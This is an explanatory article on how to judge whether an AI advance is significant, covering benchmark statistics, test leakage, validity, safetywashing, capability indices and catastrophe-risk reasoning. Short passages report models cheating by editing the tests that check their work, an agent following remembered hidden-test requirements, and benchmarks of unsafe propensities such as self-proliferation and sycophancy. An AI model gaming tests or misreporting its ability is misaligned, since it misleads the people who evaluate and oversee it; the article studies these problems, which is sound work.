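# How to judge whether an advance in AI is significant: capability benchmarks, catastrophe risk and how to combine them

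## What it means for an advance in AI to be significant

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish test scores with nearly every new model, and the new scores are usually higher than the old ones. An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, mostly using patterns it has learned from data. People who call an advance in these models significant are claiming that the difference between the new model and its predecessors matters. They make that claim on different grounds, so two people can give opposite answers about the same model and both be right. A statistician may mean only that luck is a poor explanation for the higher score, while an official who worries about engineered pandemics may mean that such a pandemic has become more likely.

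### Benchmarks, capabilities and propensities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. One benchmark might hold 2,000 exam questions and score each model by the share it answers correctly. Another might hold a few dozen broken programs and count how many the model repairs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that designers often want the tasks to represent real-world use. The tasks are often a rough approximation of that use.

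Most benchmarks try to measure capability, which is what a model can do with good prompts and the right tools. Propensity is how a model tends to behave. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent email but refuses nearly every request for one has a high capability for fraud and a low propensity for it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that evaluators have mostly measured capabilities, although risk comes from enough capability combined with certain propensities.

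We can't tell from a higher capability score alone what a model will choose to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general capability ratings with how readily they behaved unsafely in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), and found only a weak correlation. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, had a very high general rating but showed much less unsafe behaviour than most of the models rated above it. The correlation may be different in later models.

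### Risk and catastrophe

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). Some general management standards define risk more loosely, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a possible windfall also counts as a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives priority to the narrower, harm-based definition because the main aim in this field is to protect people.

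The expected harm from an attack depends on both its probability and the number of people it would kill. Suppose a new model raises the yearly chance of some attack from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. That adds 0.02 expected deaths a year if the attack would kill 100 people, and 2,000 if it would kill ten million.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats a model's capability as a hazard, a potential source of harm that does damage only through an event and its consequences. In the biological case, the hazard is a model that contains the knowledge needed to make a pathogen, the event is someone releasing one, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The same knowledge is used in medical research, and most people who have it never take a step toward releasing a pathogen.

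Chin counts a risk as catastrophic when the harm would be widespread and severe, on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. An existential catastrophe is worse because it permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Human extinction is the obvious example, but Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a definition should also cover outcomes about as bad, such as a collapse from which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Her preferred definitions require the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She deliberately leaves "large" vague enough to allow a threshold of either 50% or 90%.

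Lawmakers define existential and catastrophic risk differently. The federal definition of existential risk in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* covers only outcomes that end in human extinction, so it excludes a permanent tyranny. California's law on the most advanced models, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Chin's definition requires tens of thousands of times as many casualties, so a risk can be catastrophic under California's law without meeting Chin's definition.

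### Five senses of "significant"

With these terms in hand, five meanings of the word separate fairly cleanly, and each has its own test.

| Sense | Test |
|---|---|
| Unlikely to be chance | Would the new model come out ahead again on a fresh set of similar questions? |
| Large in capability | Given good prompts and tools for both, can the new model do a substantial range of things that the old one could not? |
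| Consequential in the world | Do people produce, earn, learn or suffer anything different because of the advance? |
| Consequential for the chance of catastrophe | Is a catastrophe more or less likely, or its probable scale different, than it would be without the advance? |
| Able to change a decision | Would somebody with a choice to make choose differently on learning of the advance? |

Statisticians have long complained that readers confuse their sense of "significant" with the others. Researchers usually call a result significant in the statistical sense when its p-value is 0.05 or less. The p-value is the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (2016), Wasserstein and Lazar set out the American Statistical Association's position that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or its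 importance. With enough data, any difference, however tiny, will be statistically significant. If two models' errors are independent, a rise from 80% to 80.5% on a test of 100,000 questions is very unlikely to be luck, while a rise from 80% to 85% on a test of 200 questions easily could be.

The catastrophe test requires comparing the world with the advance to the world without it. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Marginal risk can be negative because, as they point out, the same systems that can speed up attacks can also strengthen defences in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

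Changing a risk is also different from finding out about it. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made its rule permanent. She favours the view that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and that humanity's later discovery that there is no way back is only evidence of it. Similarly, suppose evaluators find that a model the public has used for a year can plan a serious attack. The discovery doesn't add to the danger of the past year, but it should change people's estimate of that danger, and probably what they do next.

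Some invented cases show how far the five senses can diverge.

A new model scores 91% on a school science exam of 5,000 questions, where its predecessor scored 62%. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, and it shows a large gain in this kind of question-answering. But the gain doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, because every answer is in a textbook that a determined attacker already had. If students were already using another product that does just as well, little else changes either.

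Suppose an attack requires five steps in a row. With help from an existing model, a hostile group has a 90% chance of success at each of the first four steps and a 1% chance at the last, so its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.66%. A new model that raises the chance at the last step to 50% would raise the overall chance to about 33%, whereas one that made one of the easier steps certain would raise it only to about 0.73%. On a general benchmark of 200 tasks, the dangerous improvement might appear as two extra successes, a gain of one percentage point that would be indistinguishable from noise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a narrow capability can have large consequences when it acts through a powerful interface or affects a critical decision, and that several moderate abilities may be enough in combination.

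A third model scores the same as its predecessor but costs a tenth as much to run. It is not an advance by the capability test, but it may well be significant to hospitals and call centres that could not afford the old model.

A decision can also change when neither capability nor risk has. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80 on a certain test. Its last model scored 79.6 and its latest scores 80.2, so the company adds the safeguards, even though the difference may be due to chance. Conversely, a model can make a disaster more likely without changing what anyone does, if the company had already committed to its strictest safeguards.

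### From a score to a catastrophe in six premises

In public debate about AI, people often infer greater danger from a higher benchmark score without stating the steps in between. Suppose a new model breaks into 60% of the practice computer networks in a benchmark, up from 40%, and someone concludes that its developer should hold it back because a catastrophic cyberattack has become more likely. That conclusion rests on six premises.

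1. *The gain is real.* It may instead be luck, or the benchmark's tasks may have leaked into the new model's training data.
2. *The test measures the capability it names.* The practice networks may reward memory for well-known tricks more than skill at breaking into an unfamiliar system.
3. *The size of the step means something.* Twenty points in the middle of a scale may take far less new ability than five points near the top, in which case "twenty points" says little about how far the model has come.
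4. *The capability shows in real work.* Real networks have staff who notice intruders, and the practice ones may have none.
5. *The capability changes the chance or scale of catastrophic harm once safeguards are counted.* Attackers may already have tools as good, the developer's filters may block them, or defenders may gain as much from the model as attackers do.
6. *The change is large enough to alter a decision.* If holding the model back was already the best choice, or remains a poor one, the new estimate makes no practical difference.

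Evidence for the early premises cannot replace evidence for the later ones. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Safety benchmarks have this problem too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined how they handle the probability and severity of harm, and found that some scores depend on chains of proxies whose validity the designers assumed without justification. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends treating validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, and stating that conclusion and the conditions it requires before looking for evidence.

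Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows that an argument may lack support even when there is good evidence for each premise, because one study may not establish what the next assumes. In the network example, the benchmark may have tested a model on its own, a trial on real networks may have used the same model with extra software, and the study of safeguards may concern last year's version. All three studies could be sound without together supporting the conclusion. Reynolds gives an example from legal research, where vendors advertised their tools as free of invented answers because of how they were built, but a later evaluation found such answers on more than 17% of queries.

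Doubts about the premises also compound. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all six hold at 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. At 70% each, it is about 12%. These figures measure how far to trust this one line of argument, not the probability that danger has increased, because danger can increase by a route that the benchmark missed. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, and established methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about it.

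An uplift study avoids some of the premises. It compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model, which directly measures what the model adds. If the task is close enough to the real one, researchers don't need a benchmark score as a proxy for the capability.

### Who relies on which measure

Developers rely on benchmarks and other capability tests mainly because they can run them before release, whereas data from a catastrophe is available only after it happens. Chin notes that AI companies' safety frameworks generally include capability assessments, on the understanding that certain capabilities come before certain risks. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. How much weight a test result should get also depends on the purpose of the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives the example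 of a system that sorts items into categories. The same evaluation of that system matters more if it will be used in a hospital than if it will recommend films.

Forecasters want quantities they can extend into the future and later check, so they favour trends in capability and probabilities with dates attached. Policymakers use their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, drew on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and from the Forecasting Research Institute.

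Safety researchers care most about the fifth premise, but there is no long record of AI catastrophes to estimate it from. They test for dangerous capabilities and propensities, trace possible paths to harm, and ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated the severity of different risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power were among the risks with the highest expected severity. Such ratings can cover harms that have never happened, but they are still opinions.

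Governments depend heavily on what developers tell them. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law starts with models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers can calculate this figure, although it measures neither capability nor risk. Large developers of these models must set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new or "substantially modified" model. The law does not specify how much modification is substantial, but it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides.

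## Whether a higher score is a real gain, and in what

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those that could have been asked, and the same model would score a little higher or lower on another, equally good set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard statistics for telling this kind of luck from a real gain in language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

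### Chance

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between that score and the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that scores 60% on 500 questions, this comes to 2.2 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives the 95% confidence interval, here roughly 56% to 64%.

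Suppose a new model scores 63% on the same 500 questions. Its standard error is also about 2.2 points. If we treat the two models' scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 3.1 points. The 3-point gain is less than one standard error. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that wide about a third of the time.

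But the models answered the same questions, and that is useful information. Most questions are easy enough for both or too hard for both, and tell us nothing about which model is better. What matters is the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. Say there are 51 of these, about 10% of the total, and the new model wins 33 of them to the old model's 18. The standard error of the difference is now

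√( (d − g²) / n )

where d is the share of questions on which the models disagree and g is the gap between their scores. That comes to 1.4 points, so the same 3-point gain is about 2.1 standard errors and just clears the usual bar of 1.96. Nothing has changed except that the analyst compared the answers one by one.

But ten percent is a low rate of disagreement. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of a single score. By that rule of thumb, the standard error here would be 2.2 points and the gain would be 1.4 standard errors, which is too little to show that the gain is real. The paired method helps most when the two models are closely related.

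Repeating the test also helps, because a language model can answer the same question differently on each try. Wang distinguishes this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from which questions happen to be on the test. Averaging over many tries removes only the prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models' scores must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single tries. Pairing and averaging together reduce that to between 2 and 4 points.

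Other features of a benchmark make the naive standard error too small. DROP, for example, asks many questions about each passage of text, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller accounted for these clusters, the standard error for Anthropic models was three times the naive figure. If each passage had ten questions and a model always got either all or none of them right, 500 questions would measure its performance only as precisely as 50 independent ones.

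Benchmarks that use another AI model as the judge have a similar problem, because a different judge or a differently worded instruction would give different scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that, in tests of safety and ideology, standard errors calculated in the usual way were 53–70% smaller than corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large as it appeared.

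A gain that fails these tests may still be real. Miller estimates, on plausible assumptions, that a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to detect a true 3-point improvement 80% of the time. Smaller benchmarks will miss many improvements of that size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared five small open models on four common benchmarks and found seven pairs with scores less than two points apart. Under all four statistical tests used, chance could explain six of those gaps, while the tests gave conflicting results for the seventh.

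### The best of many

The usual 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison chosen in advance. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent benchmarks on a model that is no better than its predecessor. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a false "significant" gain, since half of false alarms are losses. The chance of at least one such gain is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, and the developer can lead its press release with that result. The remedy is to require stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) did this for a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects. After correction for all 36 possible pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

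Leaderboards select among models in the same way. The top model is there partly because it is good and partly because the questions happened to suit it, so its score tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated its size on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the tasks and re-ranking all 173 entries. By this estimate, the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also found a leading group of 13 entries that the benchmark can't reliably separate.

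Developers can also choose among variants of their own model before publishing a score. According to Yang and Chen's *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public voting platform and released the best. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors, the best would score about two standard errors too high on average, or more than 4 points on the 500-question test above. The effect is smaller in practice because variants of one model miss many of the same questions. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants may call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are, which outsiders can't observe. A developer can benefit even without changing the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that two identical copies of a model, entered separately, received different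 scores on a voting leaderboard.

Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that one model beats the next one down on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 cases the gap was too small to support the claim, even before allowing for hidden variants. Neighbours on a list of hundreds of models are bound to have close scores, and readers can still tell the top of the list from the middle. But the finding matters for a typical announcement that a model has "taken first place", because that claim compares neighbours.

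### Gains that come from something else

A gain can be too large to be chance and still not reflect greater ability. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The standard error of either score is under two points, so chance can't explain the rise, but leaked answers might.

**Leaked test questions.** Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are public. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models (models that have been through only the first, general stage of training) a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue the text. Some wrote out other test questions in full, with the options and the answers. The paper proposes a score that marks every leaked question wrong but still counts it in the total.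 If a model gets 320 of 500 questions right and 40 of those had leaked, its score drops from 64% to 56%. This is pessimistic, because the model might have solved some of the 40 without having seen them in training.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using a benchmark it had published in 2024. The tasks come from open-source projects that many AI developers train on, and the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce original human-written fixes. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

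Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, so they look for signs in its answers that it has memorized the test, for instance by rewording the questions. *CleanScore* (2026) warns against reading too much into finding no such signs. This kind of audit can put an upper limit on how much a model's score gains from remembering the published wording, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model has seen the same material in another form.

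**Wrong answer keys.** *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, and notes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, revised 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1. Grading software also makes mistakes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts sorted apparent failures on physics benchmarks into errors by the model, the grader and the benchmark. The paper concluded that models were closer to solving the leading benchmarks than their scores suggested.

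Errors like these mostly lower scores, often for all models together. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor and a second reviewer checked 612 answer keys in a medical benchmark and rejected 125. Dropping those questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points and left their order unchanged, apart from one pair that had been tied. Comparing scores across versions of a benchmark can be misleading, however. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and average accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points. Testing an old model on the original and an equally able new one on the corrected version would make the new model appear better by that much.

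Wrong answer keys can help expose leaks. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used a statistical model of ability and difficulty to find suspicious questions, the kind that strong models miss and weak ones get right. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the rest. Land then looked for models that agree unusually often with the wrong keys, possibly because they have seen them.

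A model may score higher because it had better tools or more attempts. OpenAI designed GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, and gave its own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues point out that this makes scores depend on the test setup unless every model gets one. The number of attempts matters too. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five tries 83% of the time, so a developer who counts the best of five can report a large gain over a rival who counts only the first. Each entry on the SWE-bench leaderboard combines a model with other software, which may manage its files or rerun its code, and a better score may come from either.

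A model may also cheat, earning credit without doing the work, for instance by editing the tests that are supposed to check its program. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a case between a leak and cheating. In 23% of its attempts, an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) stated requirements from the hidden tests that nobody had given it. Its predecessor never did. When researchers changed the task to contradict those requirements, the agent kept following them. A higher pass rate for the newer agent would therefore partly measure what it remembered.

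*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BenchRisk, a system for scoring how well benchmarks guard against these problems. It lists 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions. Each failure starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, and each precaution reduces one or both. For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, they can tune a model to it. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts access, which cuts the likelihood by 70% and so lowers the risk (likelihood times severity) from 0.8 to 0.24. BenchRisk adds the reduction in risk to the benchmark's score, then rescales the total to run from 0 to 100.

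McGregor and colleagues rated 26 benchmarks in five areas. The benchmarks did worst on longevity, which is how well a test stays useful as developers learn it. On longevity, 24 of the 26 scored 28 or less, and GPQA, a popular set of graduate-level science questions, scored 5. The two that scored higher, AILuminate and the private version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, keep test material secret, which also makes it harder for other scientists to check the results.

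I would not lean on the exact BenchRisk numbers.

BenchRisk's severities and the effects it assigns to precautions are expert guesses. When five reviewers scored the same benchmark separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. The top-scoring benchmark, AILuminate, shares an author with BenchRisk. The low longevity scores are easier to trust, since they mostly reflect whether a benchmark's questions and answers are public.

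### Four kinds of validity

Even if a gain is real and nobody has cheated, we still have to work out what the model has become better at. A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that it measures the quality it is named for. Psychologists, who have long had to test things they can't observe directly, break construct validity down further.

A benchmark has content validity if its tasks represent all the important parts of the quality it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark built from them is a poor test of arithmetic with large numbers, where language models struggle.

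A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests that measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematical reasoning as its example. If MATH, FrontierMath and MathBench all measure it, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others.

Discriminant validity requires that scores on a test not correlate too strongly with scores on tests of something else. GSM8K consists of maths word problems, so a model needs reading comprehension to solve them. If GSM8K scores correlated as strongly with reading scores as with scores on other maths tests, a higher score would be weak evidence of progress in maths specifically.

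A benchmark has predictive validity if models that score higher on it also perform better later. For a benchmark of medical licensing questions, this would mean that models with higher scores go on to make fewer mistakes with patients, and it takes a field trial to establish that.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts look for evidence of these qualities in 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies published on their own, so these shares may not hold for the tests in a typical model announcement.

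The review doesn't imply that most benchmarks are worthless. It considers GSM8K, for example, a generally valid test of school maths problems, although leaks have probably inflated scores over time. The problem is treating a gain on GSM8K as a gain in "logical reasoning".

### Safety benchmarks

Validity is harder to establish for safety benchmarks, because they have to stand in for harm that mostly happens outside the test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% use a pass-or-fail rate, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, as their main or only measure. This rate is only a frequency on prompts the designers chose, though some papers call it a probability. Just 36 of the benchmarks distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

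The review suggests partly remedying the first problem by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, self-harm requests made up about 0.05% of queries and requests for sexual content about 5.9%. The formula therefore gives one failure in about 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in about 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula.) The estimate assumes that real requests resemble the benchmark's prompts. It also leaves out severity, though one response that encourages a suicide may be worse than a great many explicit stories.

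The review uses a copyright example to show how to account for severity. It multiplies GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate by the share of queries that try to trick the model (about 1%), the chance that a violation leads to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600. This gives expected damages of around $14,000 a year. Only the failure rate comes from the benchmark, and the other factors are all rough.

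### Safetywashing

Safety benchmarks can also fail on discriminant validity by measuring general capability instead of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested for this using the scores of 26 chat models on a set of ordinary capability benchmarks. It found the single weighted combination of these scores that varied most across the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, and used it as each model's general capability score. It then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relationship and −100% the reverse order.

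For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. In the table, a higher safety benchmark score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety.

| Safety benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
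| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
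| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks in their sample closely tracked capability. A developer could raise its scores on those by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. The tests of moral knowledge in the sample tracked capability and the tests of how models behave did not, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring whether a given benchmark tracks capability.

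The way a benchmark is scored can cause the problem by itself. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% sure of its answers and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, gives the second model a worse score because it also depends on accuracy. For simple right-or-wrong predictions, the first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score and a 20.1% correlation with a measure of calibration error alone.

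One objection is that a high correlation with capability may reflect a real relationship rather than a flaw in the test. A model that knows more will probably repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits its users. Ren and colleagues largely accept this, and conclude that researchers should focus on the safety properties that don't improve with capability.

Another objection is that researchers can compare safety methods on one fixed model, so that capability can't explain the difference. The Brier score works well in that case. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend not to keep to such comparisons. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes unambiguous questions only for comparison with the ambiguous ones, yet Google DeepMind reported results on the unambiguous set as a safety measure. Scores on that set had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

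The correlations may not last either. The 26 models ranged from very small to fairly large, and such a wide range tends to strengthen correlations. Among today's leading models, the correlations could be much weaker. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs may once have measured something distinct from capability and later come to track it, and they recommend checking again as training methods change. Later evidence on behaviour is mixed. PropensityBench found only a weak link between general capability and unsafe behaviour in 2025, whereas the sycophancy result in the table shows a fairly strong one.

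Ren and colleagues don't consider WMDP prone to safetywashing, because a more capable model gets a worse safety score on it. For discriminant validity, however, it doesn't matter whether the correlation with general capability is positive or negative. Ranking these models by general capability would have nearly reproduced their ranking by knowledge relevant to biological weapons. If a new model answers more of WMDP's questions correctly, that is good evidence that it knows more of this material, but weak evidence that its knowledge of weapons has grown faster than its other capabilities.

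## How many benchmarks are combined into one capability index

Ren and colleagues could reduce general capability to one number because their 26 models had all taken the same tests. Anyone tracking progress over several years can't rely on one shared set of tests, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. By then the best models get nearly everything right, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

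A benchmark can be too hard to tell models apart, as well as too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's far later o1 and o3 would probably both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. This is hard to fix within one test. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test whose questions are all about equally hard distinguishes only between models near that level. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, few of them help to measure any particular model, so its score is noisy.

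Researchers keep writing new benchmarks, and nobody runs every model on all of them. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

### Averages and win rates

The simplest way to combine benchmarks into one number is to run every model on the same few tests and take a weighted average. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, does this for its Intelligence Index. Version 5, launched in October 2026, has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25% of the index. The coding share is split between FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%). FrontierCode measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes.

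An average like this is easy to understand, but it fixes how much a gain on one test counts relative to a gain on another. A 10-point gain on FrontierCode adds 1.5 points to the index, and so does a 15-point gain on Terminal-Bench, however hard either gain was to achieve. The weights reflect the company's judgement of what matters, and a chemist choosing a model might want different ones. The index also gives 5% of its weight to not making up answers, which is closer to a propensity than a capability.

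The bigger problem for studying progress is that the tests change. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 63. The company then replaced several of the tests, and when version 5 of the index came out in October, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, so the two scores can't be compared. The company now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

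Win rates avoid the need to decide how many points on one benchmark are worth a point on another. HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University, has ranked models by their mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. Win rates depend only on the order of the models on each task, not on how far apart their scores are.

But a win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model A beats model B on the first two of three tasks and loses on the third, so A's win rate is 67% and B's is 33%. Two weak models then join the comparison. Both lose to A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A still beats every other model on two tasks and none on the third, so its win rate stays at 67%. B now beats two of its three rivals on each of the first two tasks and all three on the third,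 so its win rate rises to 78% and it moves into first place, even though neither A's nor B's results on the tasks have changed.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which does not require models to take the same tests or people to set weights by hand. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. They estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Land's search for faulty answer keys relied on the same idea. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one question and uses the model's overall score on it.

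The method assumes that a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. As capability rises further, the score climbs and then levels off near 100%, and in the other direction it levels off near 0%. The logistic curve has this shape:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Benchmarks also differ in how fast scores rise as models improve. If a benchmark's questions are all of similar difficulty, a small gain in capability can take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. The formula therefore multiplies the gap by a slope, α, which is the benchmark's discrimination:

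score = σ( α(C − D) )

Rearranging this gives the gap for any score:

C − D = (1/α) × ln( score / (1 − score) )

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay critical of such scales, gives an example with α = 1. A model that scores 88% is about 2 units above the benchmark, because ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, and one that scores 27% is about 1 unit below it, because ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1. The two models are therefore about 3 units apart.

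The gap in ECI points between two scores can vary a lot with the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI's scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. By the same formula, two models that scored 88% and 27% would be about 37 points apart if the benchmark were WeirdML and about 14 if it were ARC-AGI.

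The same arithmetic can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose every slope is 1, and an old model scores 27% on an easy test, which puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty. A second model scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on a hard one. It is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, so the hard test must be 3 units harder. A third model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that test's difficulty. The third model is therefore 4 units above the easy test's difficulty and 5 units above the old model.

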